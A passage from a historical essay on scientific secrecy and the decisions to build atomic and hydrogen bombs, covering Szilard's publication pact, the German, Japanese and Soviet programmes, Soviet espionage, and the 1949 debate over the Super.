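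Szilard and his friends proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would protect their claim to priority, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain, and Tuve's laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, had doubts but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to his friend Hans Halban, the third member of the Paris group.

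Weart has pieced together why the French refused. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they expected to need the credit for new discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everybody would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also expected manuscripts circulating in four countries to reach Germany. Finally, they thought the news was already out, because an American news service had reported on 24 February that Tuve's laboratory had seen neutrons from uranium. This was a misunderstanding. The fragments had emitted those neutrons some seconds after fission, and there were too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot-Curie replied that he favoured publishing now.

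His group's second paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, gave the number of neutrons per fission as between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, and Columbia's estimate was about two. The French overestimate made a chain reaction look considerably easier than it was, and the paper convinced many physicists. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. Scientists in two places in Germany wrote independently to the authorities, and by the end of the month officials there had held a secret meeting on fission.

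Columbia also gave up on secrecy when George Pegram, the head of its physics department, decided after some delay to publish. Szilard later blamed this partly on a mistake by Rabi, who had found that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew about the results and concluded that they were no longer secret. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. The papers appeared on 15 April, so Szilard had delayed them by only about a month, although Ord writes that he stopped Fermi from publishing on the chain reaction.

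Weart thinks that the campaign nearly succeeded, and his view has some merit. The Paris and Columbia groups both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to find the neutrons, but he finds that only those two were doing such an experiment. A pact of silence fails as soon as one party breaks it, so having only two parties is about as favourable as such a situation gets. If each party has an 80% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do so is 64% with two parties and only 11% with ten. Weart also suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

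But the pact would probably have kept the finding secret for months rather than years. Szilard rented a gram of radium with $2,000 borrowed from a friend, and once he and Walter Zinn had their equipment, they detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Other laboratories would soon have done the same. Months of secrecy could still have been valuable in 1939, because war broke out in September and scientists in Britain, France and Germany then stopped publishing on fission anyway.

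### How American journals came to censor themselves

The United States was neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. Szilard pressed Briggs's committee to do something about secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since they needed publications to build their careers. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

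Szilard had already held back a paper of his own. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor and asked the journal not to print them yet. He was also using the paper as a threat, hoping to get the government to act. Einstein warned in a letter, which was passed on to Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless it was held up.

The graphite was to serve as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause fission more readily. A moderator is useful only if it absorbs very few neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found it extremely small. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper. But this time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi did not publish.

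In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on obtaining atomic energy from uranium-238. Turner had predicted plutonium, then undiscovered, without realising that it offered what Weart calls the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official scheme existed, and Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had seen no connection between their work and the fission problem.

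Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, whom Szilard had gradually won over, had found a way to organise censorship. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he persuaded colleagues on its research council to set up a committee on publications. He then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others to a few people who needed them. He expected to publish everything eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research, without government involvement. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The German army was defeating France at the time,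 which must have made the plan easier to accept.

### What the secrecy achieved

Weart's boldest claim is that publishing the American value for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists later got the value wrong and committed themselves to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Ord gives a reason to doubt this. Soviet physicists also correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize two years earlier, would have been harder to miss. Withholding it may have left the German error uncorrected, but this is far from certain.

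Keeping Turner's paper secret achieved less, at least against Germany, where scientists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July. The Soviet programme learned of the idea only in 1943, from spies. Soviet scientists then went back to the neptunium letter and found more details. The letter had been in print for three years but had not helped them until they knew what to look for.

Grace concludes that Szilard's campaign probably slowed the German project "in expectation", that is, on average across the ways things might have gone. MIRI adds that it may have made little difference in practice, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Judging Szilard by the expected effect seems fair, since in 1940 he could not have known how the German programme would turn out. Ord gives no comparable verdict and pays more attention to how unevenly secrecy worked: open papers went unread, while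 Soviet physicists realised that America was working on a bomb because famous names had disappeared from the journals.

They also disagree about when secrecy became hopeless and how much Szilard influenced the American project. Grace holds that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear programmes, which suggests that stopping it could have mattered. Ord stresses that the chain reaction was very easy to think of once fission was known. Both can be right, because the idea was easy but the French measurement persuaded officials to act. Ord also includes Szilard's role in bringing the subject to Roosevelt in 1939 among the individual efforts that shaped the American project. Grace finds no sign that the resulting committee caused the later acceleration, and Wellerstein doubts that the timetable would have been much different without it. The evidence about the MAUD report supports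 Grace and Wellerstein.

### Bohr's objection

Bohr told Szilard's group that it would be difficult or impossible to keep important results from military experts. He also objected to secrecy on principle. According to Ord, Bohr believed that the world's progress required science to be completely open and to stand above national disputes, and he saw secrecy as a grave threat to this.

One reply is that openness in 1939 meant sharing results with Hitler's government. Szilard was asking to delay publication in one narrow field, and he wanted the cooperating laboratories to keep sharing their work. Ord also sees a conflict of interest in Fermi's and Joliot-Curie's resistance, because they had their own discoveries to publish. This criticism does not apply to Bohr, who was prepared to go along with the plan despite his principles.

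But secrecy did some of the damage that its opponents feared. Scientists publish partly so that others can correct their mistakes, and censorship prevents this for friends as well as enemies. British physicists also measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it, and they did not learn of their mistake until the Americans told them. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run much of the secret work, warned President Truman that America could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Wellerstein told Grace that the people who set up the censorship had meant it to be temporary, and that even military planners had expected most of it to end soon after the war. It lasted much longer, and Szilard and Teller were among those who later argued for open publication.

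## Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union: the same idea, different efforts

By the summer of 1940, when American physicists began to censor their journals, scientists in most of the major powers had thought of a uranium bomb. In May 1939 Joliot-Curie's group in Paris filed a patent on explosives that used a chain reaction, and their associate Francis Perrin published an estimate of the critical mass, 44 tons. The German invasion stopped the French work, but Ord counts wartime programmes in all five remaining great powers: the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the American programme, with British help, had produced a bomb by 1945. The German, Japanese and Soviet efforts are therefore a test of Chadwick's last two premises, that some government will judge the bomb worth its cost and that it will succeed in building it.

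### Germany's uranium project

Germany started early, in April 1939, when Abraham Esau, who headed the physics section of the Reich Research Council, brought together scientists to explore the uses of fission. The Army Ordnance Office took over this "Uranium Club" when war broke out in September. According to the American Institute of Physics history page *Fission Research*, no other country then had a military project on fission, and German conquests soon gave Germany the world's richest supplies of uranium and heavy water.

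Even so, the project stayed small. The historian Mark Walker, in an overview for the Deutsches Museum, writes that it had a few dozen scientists in the first two years of the war. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that its budget for the whole war was about 10 million marks. That was about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, half of what the Americans paid for electricity at a single enrichment plant. The army chose Kurt Diebner to run the project, a civilian physicist of the lowest rank open to academics. Karl Becker, the officer who had arranged the takeover, was a trained chemist, but he killed himself in April 1940 after the high command blamed his office for a shortage of ammunition. His successor had no ties to science.

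In 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker realised that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that might serve as an explosive. He was thinking of element 93, which decays too quickly. Popp and colleagues say that the neptunium letter from Berkeley, which British scientists had protested about, corrected him by pointing to element 94, later named plutonium. Ord thinks that the countries that could have used the letter overlooked it. If Popp and colleagues are correct, the letter did help the enemy, but only with an idea. Germany had no working cyclotron except a very small one in Bonn, while the United States had nine. Without a cyclotron or a reactor, nobody could make enough plutonium to study. In a February 1942 review, army officials praised the new explosive in the introduction and conclusion, but otherwise mentioned it only in an appendix and cited no research on it.

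The German scientists spent most of their effort on reactors. In May 1940 the army chose heavy water over graphite as the moderator, because Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg had measured that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Ord, like most historians, treats their result as an error. Popp and colleagues argue that the measurement was correct for German graphite, which was less pure than American graphite. If they are right, the value that Fermi withheld in 1940 would still have helped the Germans, because it showed that purer graphite could work as a moderator. Richard Rhodes told Kelly that he saw no real evidence for the story that a German scientist falsified the measurement to prevent a bomb.

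The arrangement of the uranium mattered too. Fermi and Szilard realised in July 1939 that separate pieces of uranium work better in a reactor than an even mixture with the moderator, and Szilard soon settled on a regular lattice. The Germans mostly used alternating layers, and according to Ord they first tried a lattice in February 1945. That reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany, came close to sustaining a chain reaction, but Allied troops arrived a few weeks later. Until the middle of 1942, Germany and the United States had been roughly level in reactor experiments, and physicists in both countries had seen neutrons multiply. But the German experiment that showed this contained about half a tonne of uranium, and by December 1942 Fermi had more than forty tonnes of uranium and its oxide in the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

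In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, German scientists received orders to stop any research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army concluded that uranium could not affect the outcome and handed the project back to the Reich Research Council. The scientists needed new patrons, partly to avoid being called up to the front. Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate who led the theoretical work, told political leaders that uranium-235 and element 94 would be explosives of unimaginable effect. According to Walker, Heisenberg argued that the Americans were probably working on them, but did not promise a bomb in time to win the war.

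The armaments minister, Albert Speer, supported further research, but in June 1942 he became convinced that developing a bomb was futile. He started the programme to build the V-2 rocket only after that. It cost 2 billion marks, two hundred times the uranium budget, and Popp and colleagues estimate that it burdened the German economy about as heavily as the Manhattan Project burdened the American one. So the German government was able and willing to gamble on an enormous weapons project.

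### Explanations for the German decision

Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, notes that historians disagree about whether Germany wanted a weapon or only a source of energy, and about whether the scientists were helping or obstructing the project.

One explanation is incompetence. Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who inspected the German laboratories for the Americans, thought the Germans had not understood how a bomb would work, and the historian Paul Rose later agreed. They could point to Heisenberg's first calculation after the news of Hiroshima, which was badly wrong. The British recorded it with hidden microphones at Farm Hall, the English country house where they held ten German scientists in 1945. Physics World, however, cites the army review of February 1942 as evidence that Heisenberg and his colleagues had known a bomb needed fast neutrons.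 But Popp and colleagues found that the review's technical part left out the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the reaction a bomb depends on.

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker contends that nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive understanding of the bomb by the summer of 1942 either. Reed (2025), reviewing the book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, objects that the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the MAUD report and the Compton report had already dealt with critical mass, explosive energy and practical engineering. Reed is right that the Allies were well ahead on this. Their understanding was imperfect, but it was good enough for a minister to base a decision on.

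The scientists preferred a moral explanation. At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker said they had not succeeded because they had not wanted to, on principle. Otto Hahn answered that he did not believe it, and another of the ten, Erich Bagge, called it absurd. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, quotes Heisenberg as saying that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. That sounds more like fear of failing with so much at stake than a refusal to arm Hitler.

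After the war Heisenberg and Weizsäcker also claimed that their visit to Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 was meant to persuade physicists everywhere not to make bombs. Walker thinks Heisenberg wanted to find out how far the Americans had got. There may have been some restraint, meaning a decision not to pursue a weapon that looked feasible and useful. Heisenberg did block a plan to take Bohr's cyclotron to Germany, for example. But most of the evidence for restraint comes from men explaining themselves after losing the war.

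The most convincing explanation is timing. In Walker's account, Germany did not seem to need a new weapon while it was winning, and once it was losing, a bomb seemed too far off. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939*, is much more sympathetic to Heisenberg but similarly argues that he found a bomb possible in principle but far too expensive to build during the war, and that the government dropped the idea in 1942. Popp and colleagues add that nobody in Germany did the calculation that Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days, so officials never had a figure that made the expense look worthwhile. Frisch and Peierls had trained in the same scientific tradition as the members of the Uranium Club, but were working in Birmingham because the Nazis had driven Jewish scientists out of the universities.

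Popp and colleagues think that even a determined German effort could not have produced a uranium bomb. They consider a few plutonium bombs by 1944 just conceivable, if a large project had begun by about the middle of 1940 and nearly everything had gone well despite Allied bombing. But Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for such a project. In their view, Germany never started a bomb programme, so it did not fail at one. Walker has written that whether Germany tried depends on what one means by trying, since the scientists did as much as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues dispute that the scientists did all they could, pointing out that many of the leading figures had time to publish on other subjects throughout the war.

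### Japan

The Japanese army and navy each supported a project. Yoshio Nishina led the army's in Tokyo, and Bunsaku Arakatsu led the navy's in Kyoto. Ord dates the government's commitment to 1941 and says that the work quickly grew to about 100 researchers. Japan had the expertise, and with two cyclotrons in 1939 it was better equipped than Germany. But it had very little uranium, and its scientists never got beyond laboratory research on enrichment. Rhodes, giving rough figures from memory, told Kelly that a full-scale plant would have taken about a third of the country's electricity and, for one method, more copper than the country produced in a year. In April 1945 an American air raid destroyed much of the army's equipment.

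According to Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a committee of physicists advising the Japanese navy agreed in 1943 that a bomb was possible, but doubted that any country, even the United States, could make one in time for the war. Chadwick had reasoned from much the same physics that some country would soon act. The Japanese committee was wrong about the United States, but its inference was as natural as his.

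### The Soviet Union: 50 people and a great deal of information

Soviet physicists saw without foreign help that a bomb might be possible. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, and Ord writes that its scientists were the only ones outside Britain who definitely worked out for themselves that a bomb needed fast neutrons. In a letter published by the Wilson Center, a physicist from Kharkov reported that a commission of the Academy of Sciences had approved a method of enrichment, and that he and a colleague had since devised a better one. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the government had more urgent uses for its scientists.

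Georgy Flyorov was one of those who left physics for the war. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. In 1942 he noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, and concluded that it was secret because the scientists were making weapons. He wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume with a bomb as its goal, according to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Others may have noticed the missing papers earlier but done less about it. Ord dates Flyorov's inference to 1940, but the American journals only began to censor themselves in the middle of that year, and the Nuclear Museum dates his letters to 1942.

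Flyorov's letter probably helped to start the Soviet programme, but Stalin's government had better evidence than gaps in a journal. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister with access to secret files, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, about two months after the committee finished it. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that Soviet leaders had assumed nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and that the intelligence changed their minds. The Wilson Center says that both the scientists and the intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

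Igor Kurchatov, a physicist of about 40, led the programme in Moscow with some 20 scientists and 30 support staff. They did not hide it well. Ord tells of a visiting physicist who got lost and asked some children for directions, and one of them sent him to the place over the fence "where they're making the atomic bomb." In September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading for more support in a letter to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, whom Stalin had put in charge of the work. At that time the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, and the Soviet government knew a good deal about it. Knowing that a rival was building the bomb was evidently not enough to make a government at war build one too.

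### What the spies contributed

Soviet intelligence collected 10,000 typewritten pages in total, by one Soviet estimate. The most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who joined the British project in 1941. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs. Others included Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, and George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. The sources rarely spied for money. The Soviet Union was an ally for most of this time, and its recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than offers of money.

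Spies supplied some ideas that Soviet physicists had missed. The physicists had considered only reactors with uranium and moderator evenly mixed, and in 1940 they calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 they learned from spies that the British and Americans expected natural uranium to work, and almost immediately discovered the lattice arrangement for themselves. They also learned of the plutonium bomb that month, and in October 1945 Fuchs supplied a very detailed account of the American one.

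Historians often estimate that all this saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord reports that Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945, when the Americans published it. This is an estimate of how much longer the programme would have taken without spies, assuming the Americans still built a bomb, used it and described how they had done so. It is little help in judging when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb if the Americans had never built one.

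The best evidence of what Soviet physicists could do unaided is the bomb of their own design that they successfully tested in 1951. The bomb they tested on 29 August 1949 was largely a copy of the American one, as its chief designer, Yuli Khariton, acknowledged in the 1990s. His team already had its own design, which was lighter and more powerful, but it was safer to start with one that had worked before. The 1951 test fits the estimate of one to two years fairly well, although by then the team had also learned a great deal from making the copy.

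The Soviet project was short of uranium as well as information. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain had gained control of about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Kurchatov later said that uranium seized in Germany had allowed his first plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier. If he was right, a few lucky finds in German warehouses saved about as much time as all the spies together did, by the lower estimate of the spies' contribution.

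### Hiroshima as proof

Stalin's government greatly expanded its bomb programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Ord calls the feasibility of the bomb one of the most important secrets of the war, although it was only a single bit of information. Before Hiroshima, a government risked spending a fortune on a bomb programme and getting nothing.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a bomb would cost C, that having it would be worth V, and that the government thinks the project has a probability p of succeeding. The project is worth starting only if

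pV > C.

If p is 20%, the bomb has to be worth more than five times its cost. Once somebody has exploded one, p is close to 1 for any large industrial state, and the bomb only has to be worth slightly more than it costs. Hiroshima also raised V for the Soviet Union, because a rival now had the weapon and had used it. The two effects are difficult to separate because Hiroshima both proved the bomb possible and made it frightening.

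The German scientists at Farm Hall received the same proof with almost no technical detail. Heisenberg at first dismissed the report as the work of some dilettante. Once he accepted it, he knew the critical mass had to be small enough for the Americans to have produced it, and within about a week he gave his colleagues a much better calculation. Rhodes considers the new figure about right, while Walker says it was still inaccurate. Either way, Heisenberg made more progress on the question in that week than in the previous six years, when he did not know whether it was worth pursuing.

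The Americans then published much of the rest. On 12 August they released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, which discussed plutonium in some detail (APS News, 2024). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it because the scientists would soon scatter and talk. He wanted a clear line between what they could say and what he could prosecute them for saying. The following spring John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, judged that the papers he proposed to publish contained nothing that was not already indicated in the report.

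Ord thinks the Smyth Report would have greatly helped other countries but was of limited use to the Soviets, who mainly used it to check what their spies had told them. They did learn one thing by comparing its first two versions line by line. The first contained a sentence about an effect that could shut down a reactor, and the Americans had removed that sentence from the second. The Soviets inferred that it must be important, much as Flyorov had learned from the missing papers.

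The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after Hiroshima. The Americans had needed only three years after their own major commitment, even though they did not know whether a bomb would work and had no design to copy.

### The race against a bomb that nobody was building

In 1939, British and American scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much in such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it. Yet according to Ord, the Allies seem to have done very little spying on the German programme itself until after the Normandy landings in June 1944, though they repeatedly sabotaged the heavy-water plant in Norway.

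The Allies could look for evidence of a German bomb project in published journals. Popp and colleagues count some 500 articles on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by people whom any bomb project would have needed. Peierls followed these journals for the first few years and was reassured to find no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he surveyed six months of them with Fuchs, who was by then passing British secrets to Moscow, and neither seems to have been greatly alarmed. In March 1944 Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, examined a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deliberate deception. His worry was sensible, because a stream of ordinary papers did not prove that Germany had no serious bomb project.

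Proof that Germany had no bomb came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that Groves sent into Europe behind the advancing armies. He chose scientists who knew nothing about the American project, so that they could not reveal it under torture. Towards the end of 1944 they found papers showing that the Germans had not got beyond reactor experiments. They then collected about 400 secret reports and found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb. Groves also wanted the team to account for the uranium ore that Germany had taken from Belgium, since ore still in storage could not be in a bomb, and he had an answer by about May 1945.

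Joseph Rotblat, Chadwick's Polish colleague from Liverpool, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, that the possibility of a bomb had occurred to him early in 1939, after he found that fission released neutrons. He agonised for months about whether to work on it, then decided that a British bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. After the fall of Poland, he took the idea to Chadwick. Deterrence was his only reason for joining the project, and he came to doubt it at Los Alamos, where he arrived in January 1944. Seeing how much labour and industry the Americans needed, he did not believe that Germany could manage the same in the middle of a war.

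In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and remarked that one purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat was stunned, since the Soviet army was then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Bohr's talk of the danger of a postwar arms race also troubled him. In October Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos had known this so early, but Rotblat was certain of the date, and Chadwick saw intelligence that others did not.

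Security officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so the official reason was concern for his wife in Poland. According to the museum, he was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. He did not claim to be better than those who stayed. He thought that any large group will have someone at the extreme, and he felt a special responsibility because he had helped to start the British work.

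The other scientists had mostly joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and most of them carried on. Rhodes says that scientists at Los Alamos worked day and night and later recalled having no time to think about it, while those in Chicago, whose work was largely finished, began to ask what the bomb was now for. Groves was afraid of having to tell Congress that he had spent two billion dollars on a weapon that wasn't ready before the war ended. Fear of a rival had been enough to start the project, but it continued for reasons unrelated to Germany after the rival turned out not to exist.

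### Who had the idea and who acted on it

| Country | Had the idea? | From whom | What it committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in 1939; a workable uranium-235 bomb in 1941 | Its own and refugee physicists, then the British | $15 million up to autumn 1942, then about $1.8 billion |
| Britain | Yes, in 1939 and 1940 | Chadwick and Rotblat; Frisch and Peierls | A research programme, then a team sent to join the Americans |
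| France | Yes, by May 1939 | Joliot-Curie's group | Laboratory work and patents, until the German invasion |
| Germany | Yes, in 1939; plutonium in 1940 | Its own physicists, perhaps with help from an American paper | A few dozen scientists and about 10 million marks |
| Japan | Yes, by 1941 | Its own physicists, using published research | About 100 researchers |
| Soviet Union | Yes, by about 1940; plutonium in 1943 | Its own physicists; plutonium from spies | About 50 people in 1943, and a crash programme after Hiroshima |

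The second column strongly supports Chadwick's first two premises. Within about two years of the discovery of fission, physicists in six countries had thought of a bomb, despite war and censorship. The last column gives much less support to the third premise, that somebody will judge the bomb worth the cost. Before August 1945 only one of the six governments, by far the richest, paid for it on the necessary scale.

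The governments did not decide independently either. The French measurements of 1939 helped bring about the German project, and fear of that project drove the British and American efforts. The British report helped persuade Washington and alerted Moscow, and the American bomb led the Soviet government to turn its small programme into a large one. Walker finds it hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Japan. The German and Japanese authorities, who had no firm knowledge of anyone else's success, decided against a full-scale attempt.

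A determinist can fairly reply that neither of them gave up the bomb for good. They were asking whether it would be ready for the war they were fighting, and might have answered differently if they had been planning for twenty years of peace. The Soviet design of 1951 also suggests that another country could have worked out the physics without copying. These are good reasons to think someone would have built a bomb eventually, but they don't show that anyone else would have done so in the 1940s, because no other government had made the necessary commitment before it saw the American bomb work.

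## The hydrogen bomb: advice to refrain, and why it was overruled

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the American government had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start fusion, in which the nuclei of heavy forms of hydrogen, mainly deuterium, join and release energy. Deuterium is cheap and has no critical mass, so designers who can start the reaction can make the explosion larger by adding more fuel, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry.

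American physicists had been working on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to develop the bomb with high priority. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi, Rabi, Conant and Seaborg were among its nine members. Unlike Chadwick, who had nobody to talk to in 1941, they could discuss the question with one another.

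### The advice of October 1949

The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse the proposal. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe and had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons, asking for more fissile material, more bombs for battlefield use, and tests of the "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

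The General Advisory Committee's 1949 report gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but warned that nobody could be sure a design would work without building and exploding it.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The difference comes from geometry. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and area grows with the square of the radius, so

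area destroyed ∝ energy^(2/3).

A bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys a hundred times the area, so several smaller bombs use their energy more efficiently. Few targets except large cities are big enough to need a Super. The majority wrote that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They were also alarmed about radioactivity, and concluded that a super bomb should never be produced and that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that one was feasible.

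They gave two answers to the objection that the Russians might build it anyway. They thought it far from certain that the Russians would have one within a decade. They also argued that if the Russians did, an American programme would not have deterred them, and the existing stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for reprisals as a Super. The second answer is more important, because it would be a reason not to build first even if a Soviet hydrogen bomb were certain.

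Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex that used stronger language but left more room for a change of policy. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if a country broke the pledge. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edition of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, quotes Fermi as saying he had wanted to try to "outlaw the thing before it was born."

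In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum sent to Truman in November, all five commissioners accepted that the Russians knew the ideas and could probably develop the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. Three of them, David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, still advised against developing it. They accepted most of what Chadwick believed about rivals but drew the opposite conclusion. Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The memorandum also gave a practical reason for doubt: by 1956, Supers might not enable the United States to destroy a much larger total area than it could by continuing to make fission bombs.

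### The case for going ahead

Edward Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, they had no power to prevent it and could only delay it by some years. After the Soviet test in 1949 he campaigned for the bomb, as did Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez at Berkeley, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon.

Herbert York, a physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, summarises the case made by the Super's supporters in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. They held that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, so giving up the Super would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a witness at the 1954 hearing, probably Alvarez, recalled fearing that Americans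 would wake up one day to pictures of a huge explosion off the coast of Siberia. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not.

Gordon Dean, who sided with Strauss on the commission, made the most careful version of the argument. He thought that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, might shake the confidence of Western Europe, and would do no good with the Soviet government. He also thought that a single weapon able to obliterate Moscow might persuade Soviet leaders to postpone a war. But he and Strauss recommended first approaching the Soviet government in secret about controls on all weapons of mass destruction, and developing the bomb only if that failed and the military agreed.

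On 31 January 1950, Truman decided that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and announced the decision. By the usual account of his meeting with his advisers that day, he asked whether the Russians could build one and, when told they could, said that the United States had no choice. His conclusion also depended on the belief that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would be dangerous even to a country with a large stock of atomic bombs, which the General Advisory Committee had disputed.

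### A programme without a design

Truman had approved a weapon that nobody knew how to make. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a witness, probably the physicist Hans Bethe, said there was no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950. New calculations at Los Alamos then undermined the optimism of the previous autumn, and the existing plan looked worse and worse. He said that for about a year, more people would not have speeded up the work.

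In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of a way to use a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion of any size. According to York, they did so during the last calculations for an experiment that the United States had planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. The first full test, code-named Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), nearly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The committee had correctly expected success within five years, but it was partly lucky, because the design it had been considering did not work.

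The new design also changed Oppenheimer's mind, and his explanation became his most quoted remark on the subject. He told the hearing on 13 April 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He was comparing the unpromising plan of 1949 with the idea of 1951, and he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951. People often cite the remark without this context, as an admission that scientists cannot resist a weapon they know how to make.

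His accusers were treating his opposition to the bomb as a reason to doubt his loyalty, so it helped him to present that opposition as a judgement about an inferior design. Time reported that under cross-examination he conceded the majority annex had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort. His later conduct does not fit the remark very well either. In 1952, more than a year after seeing the design he called sweet, he led a group that urged the government not to test it.

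### The attempt to postpone the first test

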